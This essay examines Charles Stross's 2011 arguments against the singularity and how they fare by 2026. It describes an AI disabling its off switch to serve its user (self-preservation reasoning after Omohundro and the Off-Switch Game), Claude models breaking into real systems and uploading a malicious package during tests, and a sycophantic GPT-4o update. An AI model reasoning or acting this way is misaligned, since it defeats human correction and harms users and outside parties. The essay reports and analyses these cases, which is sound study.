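# Charles Stross's 2011 arguments against the singularity, and how they look in 2026

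## What Stross claimed in 2011, and how firmly

In June 2011 the British science-fiction writer Charles Stross published an essay called "Three arguments against the singularity" on his blog, Charlie's Diary. The singularity is a supposed future point at which machines more intelligent than people make further change too fast or too strange to foresee. Stross thought it unlikely, and argued that nobody needs a machine with a human mind. He also argued that copying human minds into computers would start a religious war, and that the copies would long for the physical world. He saw no way for us to find out whether we already live in a simulation. He expected machines to look after people more and more attentively, but he did not expect runaway growth in machine intelligence.

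Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) brought the essay to general readers on 22 June. CodeProject, a site for programmers, has a full copy with more than 250 comments. Stross wrote many of them, and some of what he says there is milder than the post.

### The author of "Accelerando"

Stross opens by explaining that he wrote the piece to correct readers of his novel "Accelerando" (2005) who kept emailing him on the assumption that he was a zealot for the singularity.

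It was an easy mistake to make. "Accelerando" follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century and beyond. Near the start, researchers are copying the nervous systems of lobsters into computers, one neuron at a time. A few decades later, people and their software are taking planets apart to build computers around the sun. By the end, minds that no human can understand have taken over the inner solar system, and the remaining humans have fled. Many chapters include passages written like news bulletins that track the solar system's total computing power, and one of these passages defines the singularity as "a vanishing point beyond which extrapolating progress becomes meaningless". Some readers still use the book as a rough forecast. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a post on the forum LessWrong, strings these bulletins together to show what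 decades of AI-driven acceleration might feel like.

Stross's reputation predated "Accelerando", which came out in July 2005 and joins up stories that Asimov's Science Fiction had published from 2001 to 2004. *Charles Stross Attains Posthuman Status* (2005), an April Fool's Day piece in the magazine Locus by "Paoli du Flippi", announced that he had left the human condition after buying a games console. Three weeks before the 2011 post, the podcaster Nikola Danaylov, in *Charlie Stross* (2011), called "Accelerando" a "seminal singularity book" and partly credited it for his blog's existence.

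Stross had publicly endorsed some of the novel's ideas, so readers were not simply confusing him with his plot. HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)* quotes an interview from the time of the book's publication in which he took mature nanotechnology by the late twenty-first century as a given and saw no real practical obstacle to connecting human brains directly to computers. But he never presented the result as good news in the novel. In a later comment under the LessWrong post, he calls the book "a lot less optimistic" than its readers suppose. Its narrator, the family's robot cat, is a superhuman AI that has worked out how easily people fall for a pet. The human "survivors" of the last chapter are simulations that the cat runs for its own purposes.

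### Four ideas the post takes for granted

Stross tells anyone who does not know the background to stop and read it first. It comes to four ideas.

The singularity in its modern form comes from a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, also a science-fiction writer. Vinge reasoned that once something smarter than a human exists, it will drive further progress, and people will no longer be able to predict what follows. Besides AI, he considered two other routes to superhuman intelligence: linking people and computers so closely that the user counts as superhuman, and improving the brain biologically. Stross doesn't discuss either of these in his post, and in the comments he says he is all for amplifying human intelligence.

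A *hard takeoff* is a rise from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within a very short time, through self-improvement. A *slow takeoff* is the same rise spread over years, with AI still driving the acceleration. *Against The Singularity*, a critical essay, quotes an advocate's arithmetic for the extreme case. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

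2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. That result depends on speed of thought being the only limit on hardware progress, and on factories and experiments keeping up.

*Mind uploading* means copying a person's mind into a computer by scanning the brain and simulating it. Stross associates the idea with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also proposed a gradual version in which artificial parts replace the brain's tissue little by little, so that the person's consciousness continues without interruption.

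The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the *simulation argument* in 2003. It concerns ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of a past world detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become able to run such simulations, almost none that can run them choose to, or we are almost certainly in one.

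### The post in its own order

Stross begins with preliminaries, including the "short version" that Santa Claus doesn't exist. He then admits that he can't prove anything, and discusses his three subjects in turn.

Stross begins with AI and gives it the most space. He says superhuman AI would first require *human-equivalent AI*, his term for a machine with the general intelligence of a person. He tends to assume that such a machine would also be conscious and have *volition*, meaning aims of its own rather than aims set by someone else. He considers this machine unlikely because human intelligence grew out of a human body under evolutionary pressure, and because people who pay for a machine want it to do work. Societies may also restrict the research on ethical grounds if switching off a conscious program might be murder. He likes his fellow novelist Karl Schroeder's idea of an AI whose sense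 of self is centred on the person it serves.

He says that only someone with a crude belief that mind and body are separate could call uploading obviously impossible. He predicts a theological fight over it, far more heated than the abortion debate, and suspects that the body and its surroundings will be harder to reproduce than the mind. He gives the simulation argument one paragraph. He can't disprove it and thinks it would make a good high-tech religion, but he objects that people inside a simulation could never show the argument to be false.

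Stross's tone changes in his summary. He says there will be no hard takeoff, slow takeoff or other "AI-mediated exponential outburst", and that machines will have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He thinks uploading may come eventually, after a holy war, but that our innate love of the living world would keep pulling us back out. He says the three ideas offer little help in building a good life, so it is unwise to live as if they will arrive in his lifetime.

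### Three strengths of claim

Stross makes claims of quite different strength in the post, and much of the argument over it comes from readers focusing on one claim and ignoring the others.

Stross says he cannot prove that a hard takeoff won't happen, that uploading won't work, or that we are not in a simulation, because he would have to show that something very complex, which hardly anyone has tried, is impossible. A careful sceptic could admit this without giving up any claim they would want to keep.

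Stross next makes a claim about likelihood, that "the prospects aren't good". His actual arguments are all about likelihood. He gives no number, so "unlikely" could mean one chance in three or one in a hundred.

The unqualified forecast at the end is much stronger, and nothing between the two passages justifies the added certainty. The forecast covers only AI. Stross leaves uploading at "may eventually" and never takes a side on the simulation argument. The certainty could be closing rhetoric, and Stross gives some grounds for reading it that way. Introducing a follow-up a week later, *Federov's Rapture*, he described the post as "a brief hit and run on the concept of the Singularity". In the comments he said that he likes to take a contrarian view of ideas to see whether he can break them, and that he had a novel coming out in under two weeks, and he invited readers to draw the obvious conclusion.

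The forecast may also have an unspoken deadline. Stross's practical advice concerns his own lifetime, and he was 46 in 2011. If "we're not going to see" means roughly the same period, the forecast runs to about the 2040s, and less than half of that time has passed.

The advice is very modest. Someone who put the chance of a singularity by 2050 at one in five could follow it without changing their mind, since planning a life around a one-in-five event is usually a bad idea. But the advice is for individuals, and a risk too small for them to plan their lives around can still be large enough to justify a research programme. One commenter pointed out that dangers from AI need examining even if a hard takeoff is improbable, and the post doesn't address this objection.

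### Hanson's complaint

The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Stross on Singularity*, calling the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Hanson did not champion the singularity himself, and Stross had just added a link to one of his posts as a piece on why it is unlikely. Hanson thought Stross had made it clear that he didn't want to be associated with singularity fans, but much less clear that he disagreed with them. Most thoughtful fans, Hanson said, would accept that designers will try to make AI helpful and free of human failings, and that unmodified copies of human minds won't stay competitive forever.

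He wanted to know when AI would appear, how fast it would improve, whether the growth would happen in one place or across the whole economy, and how fast the world economy would grow as a result. He also asked whether uploads would come before powerful hand-written AI, and how long they would stay dominant. The post barely addresses any of these questions.

Stross's own remarks partly confirm the diagnosis. He wrote under his post, "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen", which is hard to reconcile with a flat forecast of no takeoff of any kind. He said he was just deathly tired of a "cheerleader squad" demanding to know how soon they could upload themselves and leave their bodies behind.

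Still, Hanson overstates his case. Some Overcoming Bias readers replied that Stross was annoyed by zealots rather than revolted by them, and that he did disagree with the fans about timing, since he thought both human-equivalent AI and uploads were a long way off. They have a point, because calling human-equivalent AI unlikely is a sort of answer to "when". Hanson's objection is much harder to answer on speed. Stross's image of the serving hand is about whose aims the machine pursues, and a machine that serves its owners' aims can still improve very quickly or help them build a better one.

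### What events can test

Stross gave neither a probability nor a deadline, so his forecast can't be scored in the usual way, by comparing the stated probability with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event occurs by the deadline and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who in 2011 gave a hard takeoff a 5% chance by 2050 would score 0.0025 if none came by then and 0.9025 if one did. Reading Stross's forecast as a permanent 0% would be unfair, because he had just said he could prove nothing, and the reader would have to make up any other number.

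Stross had the same problem much later, when he called current AI a hype bubble in the LessWrong discussion of his novel and said he was "pretty certain" that it would burst within a few months. A reader asked him for a checkable prediction, such as 80% confidence that Nvidia's share price would stand at 80% of its current level in six months.

Michael Nielsen (2011) took a different approach in January of that year. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, he split the case for a singularity into steps and put a probability on each. He thought any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 was reasonable for the artificial-intelligence step, and argued that an estimate of 0.01 would require an insight into human thought that nobody yet had.

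The same approach shows where Stross's weight rests. Let A be the event that people build human-equivalent AI, and B the event that a takeoff follows. Then, for a takeoff by this route,

P(takeoff) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Nearly all of the post's arguments are reasons to lower P(A). For the second factor, Stross offers little besides Schroeder's idea that an AI whose sense of self is centred on its user would not try to make itself more intelligent. If A comes true, Stross therefore loses most of his case against a takeoff, even if no takeoff has happened yet.

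It therefore makes sense to examine the premises one at a time. Each is a claim about what people will want, build or resist, and evidence for or against such claims can keep accumulating with no set date for judging them.

| Claim in the post | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People have little use for a machine with a human mind and its own aims | Buyers pay for machines that carry out other people's aims, and developers stop there | Companies spend heavily on human-level general intelligence, or build machines with aims of their own |
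| Ethical worries may hold back work on conscious machines | Laws or research rules restrict the work | The work goes ahead with the ethical question still open |
| Machines will sense and respond to our needs | Ordinary people rely on machines that understand speech and take hints | Users still have to spell out every step |
| Disaster threatens only if we have self-destructive impulses | Serious harm traces back to people who wanted it | An AI does serious harm that neither its maker nor its user wanted |
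| No hard takeoff | Progress stays gradual after AI matches human researchers | AI goes from human-level to vastly superhuman in a very short time |
| No slow takeoff | AI does much of the research and the pace does not rise | AI speeds up progress, year after year |
| Uploading will meet fierce religious resistance | Religious movements fight it as it comes closer | The major faiths adapt to it or ignore it |

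The simulation argument has no row because, by Stross's own account, nothing we could observe would count against it. In the two takeoff rows, evidence against the forecasts can be much stronger than evidence for them. A single event could refute the forecast of no hard takeoff, while each year without one supports it only slightly, and hardly at all if AI can't yet do research. The forecast of helpful machines could also prove right while the forecast of no slow takeoff proves wrong, since machines might serve people just as Stross described and be used for AI research.

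## Would anyone want a machine with a human mind?

Stross's case against superintelligent AI has four premises:

1. Superintelligent AI has to come by way of human-equivalent AI.
2. Human intelligence is a product of the human body, and evolution kept it because it helped primates to survive.
3. The traits that come with it are useless to a machine's owner, so developers will leave them out.
4. Creating and deleting conscious software would raise ethical problems serious enough to be "show-stoppers".

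If all four hold, superintelligence never gets started, because nobody builds the machine that has to come before it.

Stross points out that people sleep for about 30% of the time, can be lazy and moody, and have motives of their own. He doesn't want a self-driving car that argues about the destination, or an abandoned software project that sues him for maintenance. He also asks whether it would be genocide to evolve programs towards consciousness with genetic algorithms, which produce many variants of a program and discard the worst. The restrictions he has in mind resemble those on destructive research with human embryos.

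### Capability, consciousness and volition

Stross's use of "human-equivalent" conflates volition with capability and consciousness. A machine's capability is the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. A machine is conscious if it experiences anything.

Vinge's route to superintelligence needs only capability, because a machine that can do an AI researcher's job can help design a better machine whether or not it feels anything. Laziness, moods and private motives are associated with consciousness and volition rather than capability. Stross gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will build a machine with those traits, but they don't support his conclusion that nobody will build one as capable as a person.

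That step requires a further premise that human capability can't exist without human feelings and aims. Stross never states this premise, and he seems to believe the opposite, because he also says we clearly want machines that do human-like tasks, understand our language and take hints.

One of Stross's commenters raised a possibility that Stross had left out, that only a conscious being might be able to understand language, take a hint, drive a car or play chess. In that case, anyone who wanted a useful assistant would have to build a conscious one. The commenter found this less and less likely, since machines could already do half of these things with "no consciousness required". Another reader complained that Stross had asked only whether self-improving AI was possible on a human template, not on other designs.

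### Birds, aircraft and eggs

Michael Anissimov made the same complaint at length. He worked for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied how to make superintelligent AI safe. He wrote that people didn't have to copy a bird to fly, a fish to build a submarine, or a horse to build a car, and he thought it "anthropocentric in the extreme" to insist on copying the brain.

Stross's main defender was Alex Knapp, who wrote about technology for Forbes. In *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity*, Knapp (2011) discussed both the post and the backlash against it. He thought human-level AI was unlikely, partly because he expected progress in chips to slow in about fifteen years. He said that Watson, the IBM computer that had just beaten two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!, won largely because it was fast on the buzzer, and that chess programs were poor at long-term strategy. His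 main point was that scientists had barely begun to understand what intelligence is, and he expected this lack of understanding to limit AI for centuries.

Knapp called the idea that engineers could work around the unknowns "magical thinking", though he later apologised for the phrase, according to Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2*. He argued that apes, octopuses and parrots are clever in ways that differ in kind from human cleverness, so nobody could say how far a machine had to go.

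Anissimov was right that a copy is unnecessary, but his analogy with flight doesn't help predict dates. The pioneers of flight could tell whether a machine had left the ground, while intelligence had no test that clear. A summary of the dispute by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, credits Robin Hanson with the objection that "intelligence" is as vague a catch-all as "betterness". Knapp also had a point about ignorance, but he assumed that engineers must understand a thing before they can build it. Developers of language models later made substantial progress without a settled theory of intelligence, by training large networks and measuring the results.

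Stross also used a bird analogy. When an interviewer asked him by email in 2011 about AI that rapidly improves itself, he compared the question to asking in 1901 whether an ornithopter, an aircraft with flapping wings, would eventually lay eggs. He and Anissimov agreed more than either noticed, since aircraft fly but don't lay eggs. Stross's premises about motives and moods concern traits like egg-laying, which an AI wouldn't need in order to improve itself rapidly.

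### Naam and the missing incentive

Ramez Naam, another science-fiction writer, made a more economic version of Stross's argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which he first posted on Stross's blog in 2014. Naam is more open to machine minds than Stross and thinks it entirely possible to build them, but he sees three obstacles: nobody knows how, hardly anyone has a reason to pay for it, and the ethical questions would slow the work "tremendously".

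His argument about money starts from Google Search, which he took to be the most profitable AI in the world. It isn't sentient, and sentience would add nothing to its profits. A company that wanted a sentient machine would have to fund research for an unknown time, perhaps decades, with no obvious product at the end. Customers might well want an AI secretary that seems like a person, but Naam expected them to be happy, or happier, if it only seemed like one. He added that people had once wrongly supposed that a machine would need to be sentient to play chess or recognise speech.

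That last observation weakens his own conclusion, because if an unfeeling machine can do everything a secretary does, the lack of a market for feelings is no reason to expect capability to stop short of the human level. Naam opens by saying that very little work was done on "strong AI" because incentives were lacking, but then argues almost entirely about sentience. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, replied that fast artificial minds living alongside us would make the future unknowable even without an intelligence explosion. But he described those minds as having "inherently different motivations", so he too was picturing machines with volition.

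Naam's argument failed within a few years as a forecast about money. OpenAI, founded in 2015, committed itself in its *Charter* (2018) to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that the company was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". By July 2026 he was telling a podcast that we are already in the singularity, according to *August 2026 AI links* (2026), a reading list with long excerpts. Altman has products to sell, so his statements are weak evidence that the singularity has come, but they are much better evidence of what his company is trying to build.

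OpenAI framed its goal in terms of paid work and left out consciousness. Stross and Naam were probably right that few investors would pay for a machine with feelings, but they didn't foresee how much investors would pay for one that could do nearly everything else a human mind does.

### Learning from text, without a body

Stross's claim that intelligence comes from human physiology could mean that our intelligence developed that way, which is hardly controversial, or that any intelligence requires a human physiology. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, have been a hard test of the second reading.

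In 2011 one of Stross's readers guessed that a newly built mind would spend its first few months "emitting white noise and trying to eat its left foot", as a baby does. The reader thought a conversational AI would be of little use until it had spent a long time learning about the world. LLMs skipped this infancy and learned about the world from text written by people who had lived in it. This partly supports Stross, because the models' abilities derive from human bodies and human evolution through that text. But the models didn't need bodies of their own to acquire those abilities.

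Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* even dates general AI from the moment developers trained such models and began using them interactively. A user can describe a new task in the prompt and the model will attempt it, so the list of possible tasks is endless. This claim is about the range of tasks a model will attempt, and a model could attempt all of them while doing most of them badly.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The agents got the same briefs and files as the professionals, and human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable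 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best model still falls short on more than half of the projects, but a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year doesn't suggest that lacking a body puts a low limit on what AI agents can do.

In pure mathematics, AI has gone well beyond most people. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a linear rule that never stretches a vector by more than a fixed factor) on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional relative of ordinary space, sends some closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases of zero and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial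 intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

These two results also conflict with the order in Stross's first premise, in which AI reaches the human level and then perhaps passes it. AI solved a problem that generations of mathematicians could not, while still failing at many ordinary freelance jobs. It is superhuman at some tasks and worse than a competent professional at others, and it may never pass through a stage that "human-equivalent" describes well.

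Some cognitive scientists defend a stronger form of the claim about bodies, the "enactive" view that language is something living creatures do together and that no quantity of recorded text captures it. A speaker has a body, takes part in exchanges with others, and must act to stay alive. None of this is true of LLMs. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, agrees that they lack the foundations of biological minds. A person has to keep pace with events, but an LLM produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its operators could pause it indefinitely between tokens without changing the result.

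But Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, also calls these systems highly proficient users of language. He treats human-likeness, capacity for consciousness and complex behaviour as three separate matters. The lack of a body may well count against consciousness in LLMs, but it has turned out to be a poor guide to what they can do.

### Who wants the annoying parts?

Stross expected developers to leave out whatever owners found annoying, as if they would choose a machine's traits one by one. But a model trained on human writing picks up many human habits at once, and its developers then have to find the ones they don't want.

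Laziness was on Stross's list. In late 2023, users complained that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become lazy and was returning half-finished work. OpenAI replied that this was not intentional, and in January 2024 it released a version meant to reduce the "laziness". Stross was right that customers would object to the trait, but he hadn't considered that it might appear without anyone asking for it.

Other human traits attract customers. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025) found that 72% of the 1,060 American teenagers surveyed had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the older model's warmth that the company restored the model for paying users within days.

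Stross partly anticipated this. When a commenter said that a sexbot wouldn't need strong AI, he disagreed, because a good one would have to model its partner's unspoken wishes. He then imagined a "lovebot", an emotionally satisfying companion, as a neglected threat to the survival of the species. So he knew of a market for something close to a human personality, although he didn't consider it in the post. Naam's point about artifice still applies, because people can enjoy a companion's apparent moods without wanting the machine to have real ones.

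### The ethical show-stopper

At least one leading AI company now takes Stross's ethical worry seriously. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, to take effect on 12 November. The rule covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research, according to Business Standard (*Can AI 'feel' pain?*, 2026).

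The research exemption matters most here because Stross had in mind something like the rules on embryos, which bind scientists, rather than a rule for customers like Anthropic's. Three days before the rule took effect, Anthropic published results for its newest model.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, thinks even this much is a mistake. He argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (TechSpot, December 2026) reported his further objection that a model will be very hard to control if it learns in training that its welfare matters. This concern doesn't depend on whether the models feel anything. But a developer could agree with either man and still keep building.

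Some American legislators have tried to settle the question in advance. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, animals, and natural features. In those states, an abandoned software project like Stross's would have trouble suing its developer.

Concern for an AI's own welfare has not clearly slowed the development of more capable systems. In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) proposed a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, but no government has imposed one. Companies do hold models back because of dangers to people, such as a model helping with hacking.

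One of Stross's 2011 commenters gave a good explanation of why things might go this way. The commenter imagined a company boss citing a dozen studies that proved the firm's AI was not conscious, and treating the ethics as one more line on a spreadsheet. Companies have been less cynical than that, but doubt about machine consciousness has had much the same effect. Regulators can identify an embryo, but there is no agreed test for a conscious program, so a rule against creating one would be hard to write and easy to dispute. Stross only said that restrictions were possible, and they could still come if the evidence for machine consciousness became much stronger.

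### "Not intelligent"

Stross has not taken the rise of LLMs as a refutation. In "Barnum's Law of CEOs", a blog post from December 2025, he says that LLMs "are not intelligent". He writes that an LLM asked a question only generates something with the shape of an answer. He suspects that chief executives are easily taken in because LLMs produce plausible arguments, and much of an executive's job is judging between such arguments. He cites a survey in which 87% of executives used AI at work, compared with 27% of employees.

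He also cites a study in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. The study is a good one. In early 2025, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

But the tools it had tested were most of a year old by the time he wrote. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, estimated instead that AI reduced the time tasks took by about 18% for returning developers and about 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. METR thought they probably understated the benefit, because many developers were now holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. In any case, a slowdown on familiar code would show only that a tool was a poor fit for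 the job, not that it lacked intelligence, since many intelligent colleagues also slow people down.

His remark about the shape of an answer is easier to test. A tired manager may not notice when an essay sounds right but has no substance. A proof checker, however, accepts an argument only if every step follows, so it rejects text that merely resembles a proof. Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem passed this kind of check.

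Stross makes a stronger case in "On the non-use of AI in my writing process", an essay excerpted in *August 2026 AI links*, where he says he sees no reason to think LLMs are sentient. He calls them word-association mechanisms with no body and no way to connect words with things in the world. He says evolution has primed us to look for an agent behind every sign, such as a lion when a gazelle is missing from the watering hole, so we imagine a mind behind any fluent text. None of the results above shows that he is wrong about sentience.

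The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't Dethrone Consciousness* recommends keeping the two claims separate, since one can deny that LLMs are conscious without pretending that they understand nothing. Stross could take that advice without giving up much of his argument, because a machine that does human-like work without being conscious is close to what he said in 2011 that people would want.

### The robot that cleans the toilet

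In the same 2011 email interview, the interviewer asked Stross what milestone would convince him that human-level machine intelligence was less than five years away. One of his answers was a household robot that could clean the toilet or sew a new hem on a pair of jeans. He said that if he saw one, he would start stocking up on "canned goods and ammunition".

He chose well, because both jobs are harder than they sound. A robot cleaning toilets has to cope with different shapes and colours, tell limescale from dirt, and move any magazines on the tank without throwing them away. Cloth is even harder to handle, since it changes shape whenever anything touches it.

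The American company Somatic already rents out a robot that scrubs office and airport washrooms, following a plan that people set up for each room in advance. Cleaning a stranger's bathroom is harder. The NESS (2025), a sceptics' site, looked at NEO, a 66-pound humanoid sold for the home, and expected it to need a lot of supervision, with a human teleoperator as part of the service. Factory robots have since become quite reliable at narrower work. Google DeepMind (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reported that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A production line is much tidier than a home, and the household milestone still looks unmet.

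But Stross offered the robot as a sign that human-level AI was near, which is different from saying that such AI could not arrive before the robot. Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that computers find adult reasoning easier than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. On that view, there was little reason to expect a machine to clean a toilet before one produced the proof.

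## Machines that serve, and no takeoff

Instead of a singularity, Stross expected "increasingly solicitous machines" that notice what people need and provide it. In the post, he also sketched how to build such a machine. The idea came from Karl Schroeder, and Stross used it in "Rule 34", the novel he was about to publish.

### A self that belongs to someone else

Schroeder's idea starts from a theory that consciousness is a mechanism that models what is going on inside a body. Most people model their own body, but Stross points to people with brain damage who project their identity onto an outside object, or who are convinced that they are dead while still walking around. If the sense of self can be separated from the body like this, an engineer might be able to attach an AI's sense of self to its user. The AI would then experience the user's needs as its own, and would have no other self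 with competing needs.

Stross grants that such a machine might harm its user by accident, but he thinks it would be no more likely to attack the user deliberately than people are to attack their own bodies. He also thinks it would no more try to make itself more intelligent than your right hand would "grow a motorcycle" and ride off without you.

The hand is a poor comparison because a machine that looks after someone has to work out what will happen to them and what to do about it, and hands don't plan. The machine is more like the hand's owner, who may well choose to risk injury, for example by buying a motorcycle.

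Stross's novel "Rule 34" is less reassuring than his post. In it, a spam-filtering system named ATHENA works out that the surest way to do the job people gave it is to get rid of the spammers, and arranges fatal accidents for them. Crooked Timber's *Nudge Science Fiction II* connects the book with debates about "nudging", or steering people towards a choice without forcing it on them.

### Why a selfless machine might resist the off switch

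Stephen Omohundro (2008) had already made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He reasoned that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and improve its own abilities, because these all help it achieve the goal. His example was a chess robot, which can't win more games once someone switches it off. The argument doesn't require the robot to fear death or have a self.

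Suppose that a machine of Schroeder's kind looks after Ann, who has a heart condition, and that all it cares about is whether she gets through the year in good health. Her chance is 90% with the machine running and 60% without it. There is a 20% chance that her family will switch it off straight away. If the machine leaves the switch alone, Ann's chance is

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84

If the machine disables the switch, Ann's chance is 0.90. The machine's own survival has no value in this calculation, yet the machine has a reason to protect itself. It has the same kind of reason to spend Ann's savings on a second computer, or to make itself better at diagnosis, if either would raise her chance further.

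But the answer depends on the numbers. If the family would replace the machine with a better one that gives Ann a 95% chance, leaving the switch alone yields 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91, and the machine should allow the change. It might also count Ann's wish to stay in charge as one of her needs. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a machine unsure of what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off, because the decision is evidence of what they want. This reason weakens if the machine is confident that it knows best, or if it thinks the person decides badly, as it might with a confused patient.

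Omohundro's argument shows that attaching the machine's self to the user isn't enough to make the machine safe, though it doesn't prove that a devoted machine would turn dangerous. Stross offers no other safeguard.

### How the service turned out

Stross's forecast that machines would serve people has held up well. If someone pastes an error message into an AI assistant without asking anything, the assistant will usually explain the fault and suggest a fix. Such assistants are very close to the computers he described, which take hints and don't need every step spelled out.

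Developers built machines that serve people without using Schroeder's design. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to write and rank answers, then trained versions of GPT-3 to produce the kind of answer that people ranked highly (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Customers wanted a machine that did as they asked, much as Stross had said.

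But this method rewards answers that people like, which don't always do them good. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trials with users had gone well. Such trials are bad at catching a model that is too eager to please.

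The cases against Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, are much more serious. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into a harmful dependence. Other families also sued, and in late 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with several of the families, so no trial established how far its chatbots were to blame.

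Stross wrote that "we're only at risk of disaster if we harbour self-destructive impulses". He was presumably thinking of humanity as a whole. But among many millions of users, some will always be in crisis. A good carer knows when to resist what these people seem to want, and a machine that instead reflects their mood back at them is more dangerous to them than to anyone else.

### Harm that nobody wanted

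A different kind of failure occurred in 2026, in which nobody involved had a self-destructive impulse. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them access to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

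Like ATHENA, the models were doing the job they had been given, not rebelling against the people who gave it. A user-centred self might not have helped, because Schroeder's design protects only the user, and the systems the models broke into belonged to strangers.

Stross's sentence still holds if "disaster" means a catastrophe for humanity, since none of this was one. But his reasoning fails, because he inferred safety from obedience, and these models did harm while trying to obey. He could reply that connecting a hacking tool to the internet by mistake was itself self-destructive, but then almost any accident would count, and his claim would mean only that we are safe unless we do something dangerous.

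One of the post's first readers was uneasy about this part of the argument. He wrote that he wouldn't rely on nobody wanting to build a dangerous machine, because he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build one tomorrow "and damn the consequences".

### What an "AI-mediated exponential" would be

Growth is exponential if a quantity keeps doubling in the same amount of time. It is AI-mediated if progress would slow markedly without the work AI does. Stross's forecast is wrong if growth is both exponential and AI-mediated for long enough to matter.

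If AI cut the doubling time once, from a year to six months, and it then stayed at six months, that would be enough for an AI-mediated exponential. An explosion would require doubling times to keep getting shorter, as in the runaway series where each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

The best-known measure of AI's growing abilities comes from METR, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then have AI agents try the same tasks. They fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. In simplified form it is

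P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 1, an agent with a five-hour horizon has a 20% chance on a twenty-hour task.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a professional's job for five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and notes that agents do worse on messier work.

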